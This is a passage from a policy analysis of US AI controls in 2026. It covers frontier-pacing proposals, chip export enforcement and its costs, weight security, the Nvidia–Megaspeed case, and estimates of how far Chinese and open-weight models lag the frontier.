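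Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower improvement in what AI models can do, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes its main requirements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
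- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each lab, with roughly the same access as employees.
- The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.

These rules mostly govern what labs do with their own models, including their weights. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also supports three bills to slow China, including the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, both on chips.

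Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports most of the plan but would rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research than block models. Computing power would be easier to measure. Blocking a model requires officials to judge how dangerous it is, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for them to do so without disputes.

Lifland's group also modeled the waiting period. If it applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that a lab slows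 down little when it holds back one activity and continues the others.

How easily the government could block a model depends on the details of the law. Anthropic had earlier circulated a bill that would have let officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates objected, saying this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise part of the bill.

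President Trump prefers voluntary measures. On September 29, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. But they have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

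The accord's layers are less independent than they look, because a company that wants to ignore a problem also hires the auditor. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar criticism of the outside monitoring that Amodei proposed in September. Karpf argues that bank regulators are effective because they can call on serious government penalties, and that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this criticism, as it would give the government power to block models.

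| Proposal | Levers it touches | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Chips, and researchers and their work | Every country |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chips and weights, alongside threats of sabotage | Rival states and rogue actors |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None yet; it asks for tools | Nobody |
| Amodei's November plan | Labs' use of their own weights; chips through other bills | Frontier developers in the United States |
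| White House Accord | None directly; it covers safety checks on models | Six companies, voluntarily |

The domestic plans can't slow AI everywhere without an agreement with China. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and wants the United States to pause AI research immediately to show China that it is serious about a deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The two governments have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

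### Research, secrets and power

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would keep the ban narrow and exempt specialized uses such as self-driving cars, and they point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. Separating banned research from permitted research would be harder in AI than in nuclear science, because a more efficient way to train a medical model may also work for a general one. Enforcement would be difficult too. Interviews might expose a large secret project, but a theorist working alone leaves little evidence until someone tests the idea. As AI systems do more of the research, there will also be fewer people to interview for each discovery.

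Intrusive inspections could expose weights and trade secrets to a rival. Baker and colleagues would limit this risk with Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that some AI chips already have. The developer and the inspector each encrypt their data and agree on a program that may use it. The chip runs only that program and returns a signed result, which could be as short as "pass" or "fail". An inspector who receives only that result can't reconstruct terabytes of weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of test with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues think that hackers could probably defeat current versions. Until that changes, a government that admits inspectors' devices to its best data centers risks espionage.

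Monitoring chips and researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving one to ten people in control of it. This reply is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon and think someone could control it. Anyone who doubts either assumption would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit.

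Some of the danger comes from the devices themselves, because a chip that can block forbidden work gives whoever controls its permissions power over its owner. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make abuse harder, but it would also let a party allied with the violator delay or prevent a response.

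## What enforcement costs and where one failure defeats the rest

Companies bear most of the cost of controlling AI, and the US government spends very little. According to the trade lawyer Torres (2026), Congress gave BIS, which enforces the chip controls, $235 million for fiscal year 2026. When the government began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in one quarter. That is about 34 times BIS's funding for all of fiscal 2026, though Nvidia could presumably make up some of the loss by selling other chips to other customers.

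### Who pays for each lever

| Lever | Public enforcement | Company compliance | Lost sales or research | Strain with allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $122 million a year for BIS's enforcement unit, which also polices many other goods | Customer checks by exporters, chip factories and data centers | About $8 billion for Nvidia in one quarter | High, because most countries want American chips |
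| Model weights | Little, since labs protect their own | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale data centers at RAND's highest security level, by Nevo's estimate | Slower experiments, less sharing between teams | Low, unless rules restrict storage abroad |
| Data and model outputs | A Justice Department rule on personal data; warnings from intelligence agencies | Account checks, software that screens requests | Revenue from customers whom labs turn away | Low |
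| People | Visa screening, prosecutions | Vetting, repeated for as long as someone has access | Researchers who leave or never come | Depends on whether rules exclude allies' citizens |

Most of these costs have no agreed dollar figure. The damage from strained alliances is especially hard to estimate because it appears later and in other negotiations. For example, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) explains that the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad allows the government to lower the export status of a country that tolerates evasion. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), published by the small news site Bureaucracy Times, notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for adding five more countries, which may make it harder for those governments to defend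 their cooperation at home.

### The agency that enforces the chip controls

The head of BIS told Congress in July that its enforcement unit has 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). BIS has fewer enforcement officials overseas than there are countries whose public clouds offer AI chips. Kessler gave no separate figure for AI chips, and the unit has plenty of other work, including enforcing the export controls on Russia.

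Kessler said the staff had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Agency heads asking for money usually say something like this, but GAO, Congress's auditor, found independent evidence of poor planning. It reported that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 while its funded positions rose only from 403 to 585, and that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

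Congress has been increasing the budget, though by less than BIS wants:

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | | 25 | 65 |
| All of BIS | | $235 million | $450 million |

For fiscal 2026, BIS had asked for $303 million and 830 positions in total, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a bill that would provide $414.2 million. (Torres puts the enforcement part of the 2027 request at about $255 million, not $301 million, perhaps because the two figures define enforcement differently.)

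On paper, enforcement brings in more money than it costs, but fines are a poor measure of how well the controls work. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that in fiscal 2025 the unit's work brought in $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. Together, these sums are over three times the unit's budget. The largest fines come from established companies that have money and want to stay in business, such as the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials, which settled for $252 million. A shell company set up to move one shipment can close before regulators fine it.

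The maximum civil fine is also low for the kind of trade involved. It is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For a dealer who makes a profit of half the value of each shipment and cares only about money, smuggling would be profitable if fewer than one shipment in four led to the maximum fine. Criminal charges can bring up to 20 years in prison, which changes this calculation, but they take investigators far more time. Peters asked Congress to consider higher fines.

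The lack of staff delays honest exporters. An executive order gives the agencies 90 days to decide on a license application or refer their dispute to the president. Decisions took an average of 38 days in fiscal 2023, according to Reuters, which reported in August 2025 that turmoil at BIS had stalled thousands of applications. Waiting is expensive because chips lose value quickly. At an illustrative loss of a third of its value per year, an order of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would lose about $25 million over 90 days, a fifth of the enforcement unit's annual budget.

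### What compliance involves

In January 2025 BIS issued a second rule alongside the Diffusion Rule, aimed at chip factories. Before then, a Chinese chip designer could order a controlled chip from a factory in Taiwan by understating what the chip could do, and the factory had little way of checking. The rule presumes that such a chip is controlled. To overcome that presumption, the factory has to get evidence from a designer or packaging company that BIS trusts, vet the designer and report to BIS.

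According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, these checks cover every logic chip made with 16-nanometer or newer technology, whatever its purpose. A company that designs chips for other products may therefore have to prove that they are not AI chips. CSIS calls the Diffusion Rule's compliance burden significant but does not estimate its cost or that of the factory checks.

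The Diffusion Rule's national caps would have created another burden. CSIS expected companies to apply for licenses before their deals were final, to secure a place under the cap. Some of those deals would have changed or collapsed, so BIS's count of how much each country had left would often have been wrong, making it harder for other companies to plan.

Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment on the November 2026 rule and its customer checks, according to Morrison Foerster, and their comments may include cost estimates. The checks will probably burden small operators most, because checking who owns a customer costs about the same however many chips the customer rents. If a data center spent $500,000 a year on compliance, that would be 1.7% of the purchase price of 1,000 chips, but less than 0.02% of the price of 100,000.

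### How much leaks

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of chip smuggling. It estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS worked from press reports and other public evidence, and had to judge how much smuggling went unreported.

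How much smuggling weakens the chip controls depends heavily on where in this range the true number falls. If the chips were all H100s in one data center, running at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 of them would take more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations. The median of 140,000 would take three weeks. In practice, smuggled chips are a mix of models and go to many buyers, so even 140,000 wouldn't give any one lab a cluster that size.

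Prosecutions since then suggest that single schemes can be very large. The network described earlier, which moved $160 million worth of chips, handled perhaps 5,000 chips, and 28 networks of that size would be needed to reach the CNAS median. But in July 2026 Kessler described an indictment of three people over an alleged "multi-billion dollar scheme" to divert servers through Southeast Asia. Servers worth $2 billion would contain 50,000 chips if they cost $40,000 per chip, and three such schemes in a year would exceed the median. Peters also cites recent arrests and indictments for chip smuggling in Texas and Florida.

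These cases can't show whether smuggling has increased. BIS has more money and investigators than it did in 2024, so it should catch more smuggling even if the total amount stays the same. Demand for smuggled chips has changed too, because Chinese companies have had a legal way to apply for Nvidia's H200 since January 2026, and a buyer who can get a license has less reason to pay a smuggler.

The largest known leak came through a chip manufacturer rather than through smuggling of finished chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced AI chips that ended up with Huawei, although US rules barred it from supplying Huawei. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, put the number at more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a processor, which is enough for about a million of Huawei's two-die processors. These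 processors are weaker than Nvidia's best, but China may have obtained more AI chips by deceiving one manufacturer than through several years of smuggling at CNAS's median estimate.

### Where the next dollar does most

Another $10 million a year would pay for about 25 people at the enforcement unit's current cost per position. The government could assign them all to chip inspections, or it could start a program for a neglected control, for example by testing how well labs protect their model weights.

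The numbers in this comparison are invented for illustration. A rival tries both to smuggle enough chips to train a model and to steal a finished one, and it needs only one of these to work. Chip controls miss a share *c* of attempts, weight security misses a share *w*, and the two fail independently, so the rival succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − c)(1 − w)

Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of smuggling in the chips it needs (*c*) and a 50% chance of stealing the weights (*w*). If either is enough and the two are independent, its chance of success is 65%. BIS has already closed the easiest smuggling routes, so another $10 million for chip enforcement cuts *c* by only a tenth, to 27%, which lowers the rival's chance of success to 63.5%. Spending the first $10 million on weight security instead cuts *w* by 40%, to 30%, which lowers the rival's chance of success to 51%.

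More inspections reduce the rival's chances by 0.1*c*(1 − *w*), and the weights program reduces them by 0.4*w*(1 − *c*). Setting these equal gives the leak rate above which the weights program has the larger effect. The last column repeats the calculation for a weights program that cuts thefts by only 5%.

| Chip controls miss | Weights win if they leak more than (program cuts thefts by 40%) | Weights win if they leak more than (program cuts thefts by 5%) |
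|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 18% |
| 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 60% | 27% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 89% |

If the new program works well, the money is better spent on the neglected control in most of the cases that seem plausible. Chip inspections are the better use only where smuggling is common and theft is already rare. If the new program accomplishes little, the neglected control deserves the money only if it currently lets more through than the chip controls do.

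The 5% column may be closer to the truth for some levers. Others may already be funding a lever that the government has neglected. Leading labs, for example, already spend heavily on protecting their weights, so the first public dollar would add to large existing budgets. For text on the public web, the first $10 million would achieve almost nothing, because copies are already everywhere. The 40% column fits better where companies lack a reason to act, as with defending against a theft that would hurt the country more than the company.

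Where the money should go also depends on how the routes combine. If the rival had to beat both controls, their current leak rates wouldn't matter, and the money should go to the control where it would cut leakage by the larger percentage. If the rival's success depends only on the weaker control, the money should go there.

Nobody knows *c* or *w*. The CNAS estimate counts chips that got through, but calculating a miss rate also requires knowing how many buyers gave up or got caught. Mock attacks like those suggested earlier would help to measure *c* and *w*, and part of the first $10 million would be well spent on them.

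### Where one failure can do most of the damage

The small number of chipmakers and equipment makers helps the chip controls work, but it also makes mistakes more damaging, as the TSMC case shows. Firms in this supply chain have also broken the rules themselves. Applied Materials reached a $252 million settlement with BIS for illegally exporting equipment to a company on the Entity List. That was the legal maximum of twice the value of the transaction, so the equipment was worth about $126 million. BIS also fined Cadence, a leading maker of chip design software, $95 million for similar violations.

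BIS is another single point of failure. If it falls behind on investigations, every rule it enforces gets weaker at once. According to Peters, violators already exploit the agency's small size by diverting more goods and using more complicated networks to hide the diversion.

Much of the system also depends on companies reporting on their own customers. Because the November 2026 rule depends on what a seller knows, careless or dishonest sellers have an incentive to learn as little as possible. The due diligence requirement is supposed to prevent this, but BIS has to find out who skipped it. CSIS raised a similar problem with the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small buyers, since an exporter would normally have no way to track later transfers of the chips.

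Finally, an administration can withdraw most of these rules without asking Congress, as happened with the Diffusion Rule. Legal doubts could also weaken its successor, the November 2026 rule, which Morrison Foerster says makes "significant but contestable" claims about whether data centers broke the law when they rented chips to Chinese companies in the past.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

On November 12, 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips are the main focus of the US controls (Associated Press, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, 2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced his departure after an internal investigation into his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. President Trump had said four days earlier that the FBI was investigating.

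The alleged spy is a former executive of Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore that advertises a partnership with Nvidia. In October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies had concluded this person was passing information to Beijing. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports about Huang and the former executive. China denies trying to ensnare Huang. Before the resignation, Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or its own secrets had been compromised.

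Megaspeed also faced claims in 2025 that it had illegally shipped advanced Nvidia chips to China. In December 2025 it said there was no evidence of such exports, and Singapore says it is investigating. On the day Huang resigned, Megaspeed said it took US export law "extremely seriously", had cooperated with BIS and would cooperate with other US authorities. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its export controls. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left Firm In 2025* (2026) reports the company's statement that Huang, a former executive, left in 2025 and has no current role there.

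Nobody has publicly proved that anyone passed on secrets or diverted chips, but the case still shows how much the chip controls depend on a few people. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has authority over who gets scarce chips and how closely the company vets its customers. He also lobbied Washington to loosen the limits on sales to China, and in January he won Trump's approval to sell the H200 there. A foreign government with a hold over someone in that position could learn a great deal about the controls and perhaps weaken them without smuggling any chips.

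Outsiders also have difficulty judging Megaspeed's customer checks and the state of its chief executive's foreign ties. The company's total assets grew roughly 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press. Growth like that could be a warning sign, but an ordinary data center company could just as well have grown that fast in the AI boom of those years. Only an inspection of the chips could show which it was, and Megaspeed, the company under suspicion, is paying for the count.

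Existing US controls on people would not have covered this risk, because they don't require chipmakers to vet their chief executives. In defense contracting, the top manager of a company that handles classified work must hold a government clearance, and people with clearances must report close foreign contacts. The government could ask the same of a few dozen executives at chipmakers, equipment makers and large cloud companies. That would cost little, though it relies on those executives to report honestly.

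If the *Times* account is right, intelligence agencies noticed the problem before Nvidia or BIS did, much as they did with most secret nuclear programs. Nvidia kept running after the resignation, and Tom's Hardware reported that the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over as interim chief executive. Losing a leader therefore endangers the controls less than having a compromised one whom nobody has discovered.

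### Whether more levers mean more dependence

Adding controls on weights and people removes some of these weaknesses and makes others worse, depending on who runs the new controls.

| What could fail | Controls that depend on it now | Effect of adding rules on weights and people |
|---|---|---|
| A chipmaker or equipment maker | Chips, remote access | Some protection, since good weight security still works if chips leak |
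| BIS | Chips, remote access, some work on Chinese chips | Worse if BIS runs the new rules, little change if another agency does |
| Companies' checks on their own customers | Chips, remote access, model outputs | Worse if labs also report on their own security and staff |
| A rule that one administration can withdraw | Chips, remote access, sensitive personal data | Worse unless Congress writes the new rules into law |

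The Diffusion Rule would have scored badly on this table. It made BIS responsible for weights and staff vetting when, CSIS noted, it was uncertain whether the bureau could enforce even the new chip limits. The rule relied on certificates and reports from the companies it regulated, and BIS could drop all of it with one announcement.

The United States now leaves control of weights, model outputs and staff to the labs. This avoids overloading BIS, but it makes the same few companies responsible for three kinds of control. If a foreign intelligence service recruited a lab's head of security, it could defeat the protection of weights, the vetting of staff and the detection of distillation at once, though the chip controls would be unaffected. Outside inspectors would help only if the lab couldn't choose or dismiss them.

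A second agency, with its own inspectors and a mandate from Congress, could take on weight security. It would duplicate some of BIS's work, and the two would have to share intelligence about the same suspects. The money involved is small by the industry's standards. The Senate's bill would give BIS an increase of about $179 million, which is more than the enforcement unit's entire budget for 2026 and about what 6,000 H100s cost.

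## Which control caused a slowdown

A government deciding which control to fund needs to know how much each has delayed its rival. This is hard to determine because people measure delay in several ways and the controls now affect the same few Chinese labs at once.

### What counts as a slowdown

Release dates are the easiest measure to collect. If a lab that usually releases a major model every six months takes nine, something has slowed it down. But a lab can finish a model well before releasing it. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch in April 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). A lab that has been slowed down can also release a weaker model on schedule, so the dates don't show the slowdown.

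Most published estimates instead measure how many months a lab trails the frontier. They usually give a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader first had a model as good as the lab's best. A forward-looking gap is the time the lab will need to match today's best model. A government that wants to delay a rival cares more about the forward-looking gap, but estimating it requires a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 calculated that Moonshot's new flagship, Kimi K3, matched American models from about five months earlier. But on its past trend, Moonshot would not match Mythos Preview until late December, more than eight months after Mythos came out.

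Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the measure closest to what chip controls limit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations in March 2023 and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 in January 2026. By this measure Moonshot was almost three years behind, with less than a third of GPT-4's total. Yet Kimi K2.5 was a much better model, scoring 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, compared with GPT-4's 126. Better algorithms and training data, probably including American models' answers, more than made up for the missing compute.

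A low figure for training compute doesn't prove that a lab was short of chips, either. OpenAI, which faces no chip controls, used only 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Developers who publish their weights often want a model that other people can afford to run.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between an open-weight model's release and the earlier release of the first public closed model to score as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) makes a similar comparison on Epoch's index for every day in a five-month period, then averages the results.

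Two government bodies ran their own tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five areas, including software engineering and mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking skills, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | What it compares with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
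| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months on one index, 4.4 to 5.3 on another |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | 93 days, or about 3 months |

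The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. The two figures for Kimi K3 describe the same model in the same week. The lower figure comes from Artificial Analysis's main index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, according to scaling01. Kimi K3 was very good at those. The higher figure comes from Epoch's index, which also includes hard mathematics, where K3 trailed a seven-month-old American model.

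Chinese models also tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that aren't public. On a public mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

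According to *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, open models are 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The lag may be smaller on public tests because developers can train for them or include their questions in the training data by accident. The private tests may also happen to cover skills that open models lack.

To combine its tests, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

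p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

Analysts also disagree about what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson treat an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, which allows for noise in the scores. If they require the open model to score higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a rough calculation puts the lag at about seven months, closer to the six-month figure.

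Several of these estimates measure the lag of open-weight models, which stands in for China's lag only because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon faces no US chip controls, so export controls can't explain why its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Gaps in scores are harder still to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. That same month, CAISI tested a model that it judged to be eight months behind. A large gap in scores can also close quickly. Shen (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in an assessment of cyberattack ability where top US models averaged 76.2%. K3 did about as badly on Moonshot's own hacking test, but three months later K3.1 Pro did far better on it.

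Trends in the lag are even less reliable than single estimates. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and got a lag of zero on December 3, 2026. Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for the same day, using a different index from the same firm. Dborin had also averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks, and that average had stayed just under five months.

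### Dividing the credit

Even if everyone agreed on the lag, it would be hard to say how much of it each control had caused. Take an invented lab, and suppose we somehow know how far each set of controls would set it back:

| Controls in force | Delay |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 months |
| Chip limits only | 4 months |
| Block on distillation only | 2 months |
| Both | 10 months |

The delays don't add up, because each input can partly replace the other. A lab that is short of chips can save computing power by training on a stronger model's answers. A lab that can't get those answers can use its chips to generate and test its own. A lab without either has nothing to fall back on, and loses

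10 − 4 − 2 = 4

further months. This is the interaction between the two controls.

How much of the 10-month slowdown we attribute to each control depends on which one we count first. If we count chip limits first, they account for 4 months and the block on distillation accounts for the other 6. If we count the block first, it accounts for 2 months and chip limits account for 8.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them:

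Chip limits: (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 months

Block on distillation: (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 months

Each control gets half of the interaction, so the two shares add up to the full 10 months. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it is a convention, and no experiment could show that chip limits really caused six months of the delay.

It is also the wrong number for deciding which controls to keep. With both in force, dropping the chip limits would shorten the delay by 8 months, and dropping the block on distillation would shorten it by 6. The people in charge of each control could truthfully claim its amount, although the two add up to 14 months, more than the whole delay.

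The four months are important to the case for a combined regime because they exist only if both controls are in force. Someone who tested the block on distillation alone would find that it added two months of delay and might give up on it, but it adds six when chip limits are already in place. A government that already limits chips should therefore add the block, unless the same effort spent on tightening chip limits could add more than six months.

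An interaction can also be negative. In the earlier example, the rival looks for chips and recruits engineers at the same time, so delays of 12 and 8 months produce a total delay of only 12 months, and the interaction is −8 months. The second control adds nothing as long as the first one works.

We would need all four rows of the table to tell whether a real interaction is positive or negative, and for Chinese labs in recent years we have at most two. Until 2026 they faced chip limits but could distill fairly freely, and now they face both restrictions. A developer such as France's Mistral comes closest to the third row, since it can buy advanced chips but faces the same safeguards against distillation. But Mistral also differs from Moonshot in its funding, staff and goals, so we would learn little from comparing them.

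### Z.ai and Moonshot

The best real case so far comes from a Reuters report of November 26, 2026, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The report cites people familiar with two Chinese labs.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but had not done so by the time of the report. One person said this was partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. Z.ai had hoped to finish and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new US rule on renting chips abroad could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

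Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

The missed November date was the only delay that had already happened. The chip rule is very unlikely to have caused it, because the rule was a week old and data centers already serving Chinese labs still had months to comply. So, at face value, the safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5 by at least a few weeks, and the chip rule might add a few months.

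This still doesn't show what the safeguards would have done by themselves. Chinese labs had been under chip limits for four years when the safeguards got tighter, so attributing the new delay to the safeguards includes any part of it that came from the two controls acting together. If Z.ai had had all the chips it wanted, it might have replaced the missing answers with its own and released GLM-5.5 on time.

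Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cutoff, but the rule lets Chinese companies keep renting a limited number of chips at each site. Nobody can check the forecast yet. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026 and K3 in mid-July, so its next major model would normally be due around January 2027, or around July 2027 on a 12-month schedule.

A longer interval between releases matters because a model's lag grows by a day every day until the lab replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If every Moonshot model started two months behind, the average lag would be 2 + 3 = 5 months with a new model every six months, and 2 + 6 = 8 months with one every 12. Doubling the interval would therefore add three months to the average lag, or less if Moonshot released smaller updates in between, as it did with K3.1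 Pro.

The sources are unnamed, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. People close to a late project may prefer to blame Washington for its problems. A model as large as GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, could run late even without export controls. Anthropic and OpenAI also benefit from reports that their safeguards work.

On the other hand, anyone who says that safeguards against distillation hurt a lab is admitting that the lab relied on distillation. The admission is awkward while American officials are accusing Chinese labs of theft, so the claim about safeguards is a little more believable than the claim about chips.

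Z.ai has meanwhile kept releasing models. Three days before the report, it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, the delay to GLM-5.5 has set Z.ai back much less than the missed date suggests.

### Why the gap narrowed

The US government and people close to Chinese developers disagree about whether distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. According to AsiaOne, those close to the developers also credit advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

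The US government wants support for action against distillation, and Chinese developers want credit for their own work, so each has a reason to favor its own account. Both accounts could still be right. Distillation works only for a lab that already has a good model and good engineers, so the gains from distillation and from engineering interact, as the two delays did in the invented example. A lab would have no model at all without its engineers, and losing the answers from American models might set it back several months.

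The argument also depends on the gap having narrowed, and measures of the gap conflict. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. But Edwards and Emberson found an average lag of four months in early 2026, up from three in the years before. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's mid-2026 range, though Barry and AISI used different tests.

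Sources disagree even about how far behind open models were in the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, finds that the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1, one month later.

scaling01 tried to find out when large-scale distillation began by looking for a point where Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On Artificial Analysis's index, the Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, although they have fewer chips. scaling01 doesn't consider this a particularly good estimate, and lists other explanations. It is easier to follow than to lead, the index tests skills that labs can easily train for, and the comparison picks out the two Chinese labs that were growing fastest. On Epoch's index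 the speedup is much less obvious. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year there, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, would rather ask what the gap would look like if American labs slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers as well as distillation. If it is large, Chinese progress would slow down along with American progress, and a small lag today would say little about how quickly China could catch up.

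### How to separate the effects

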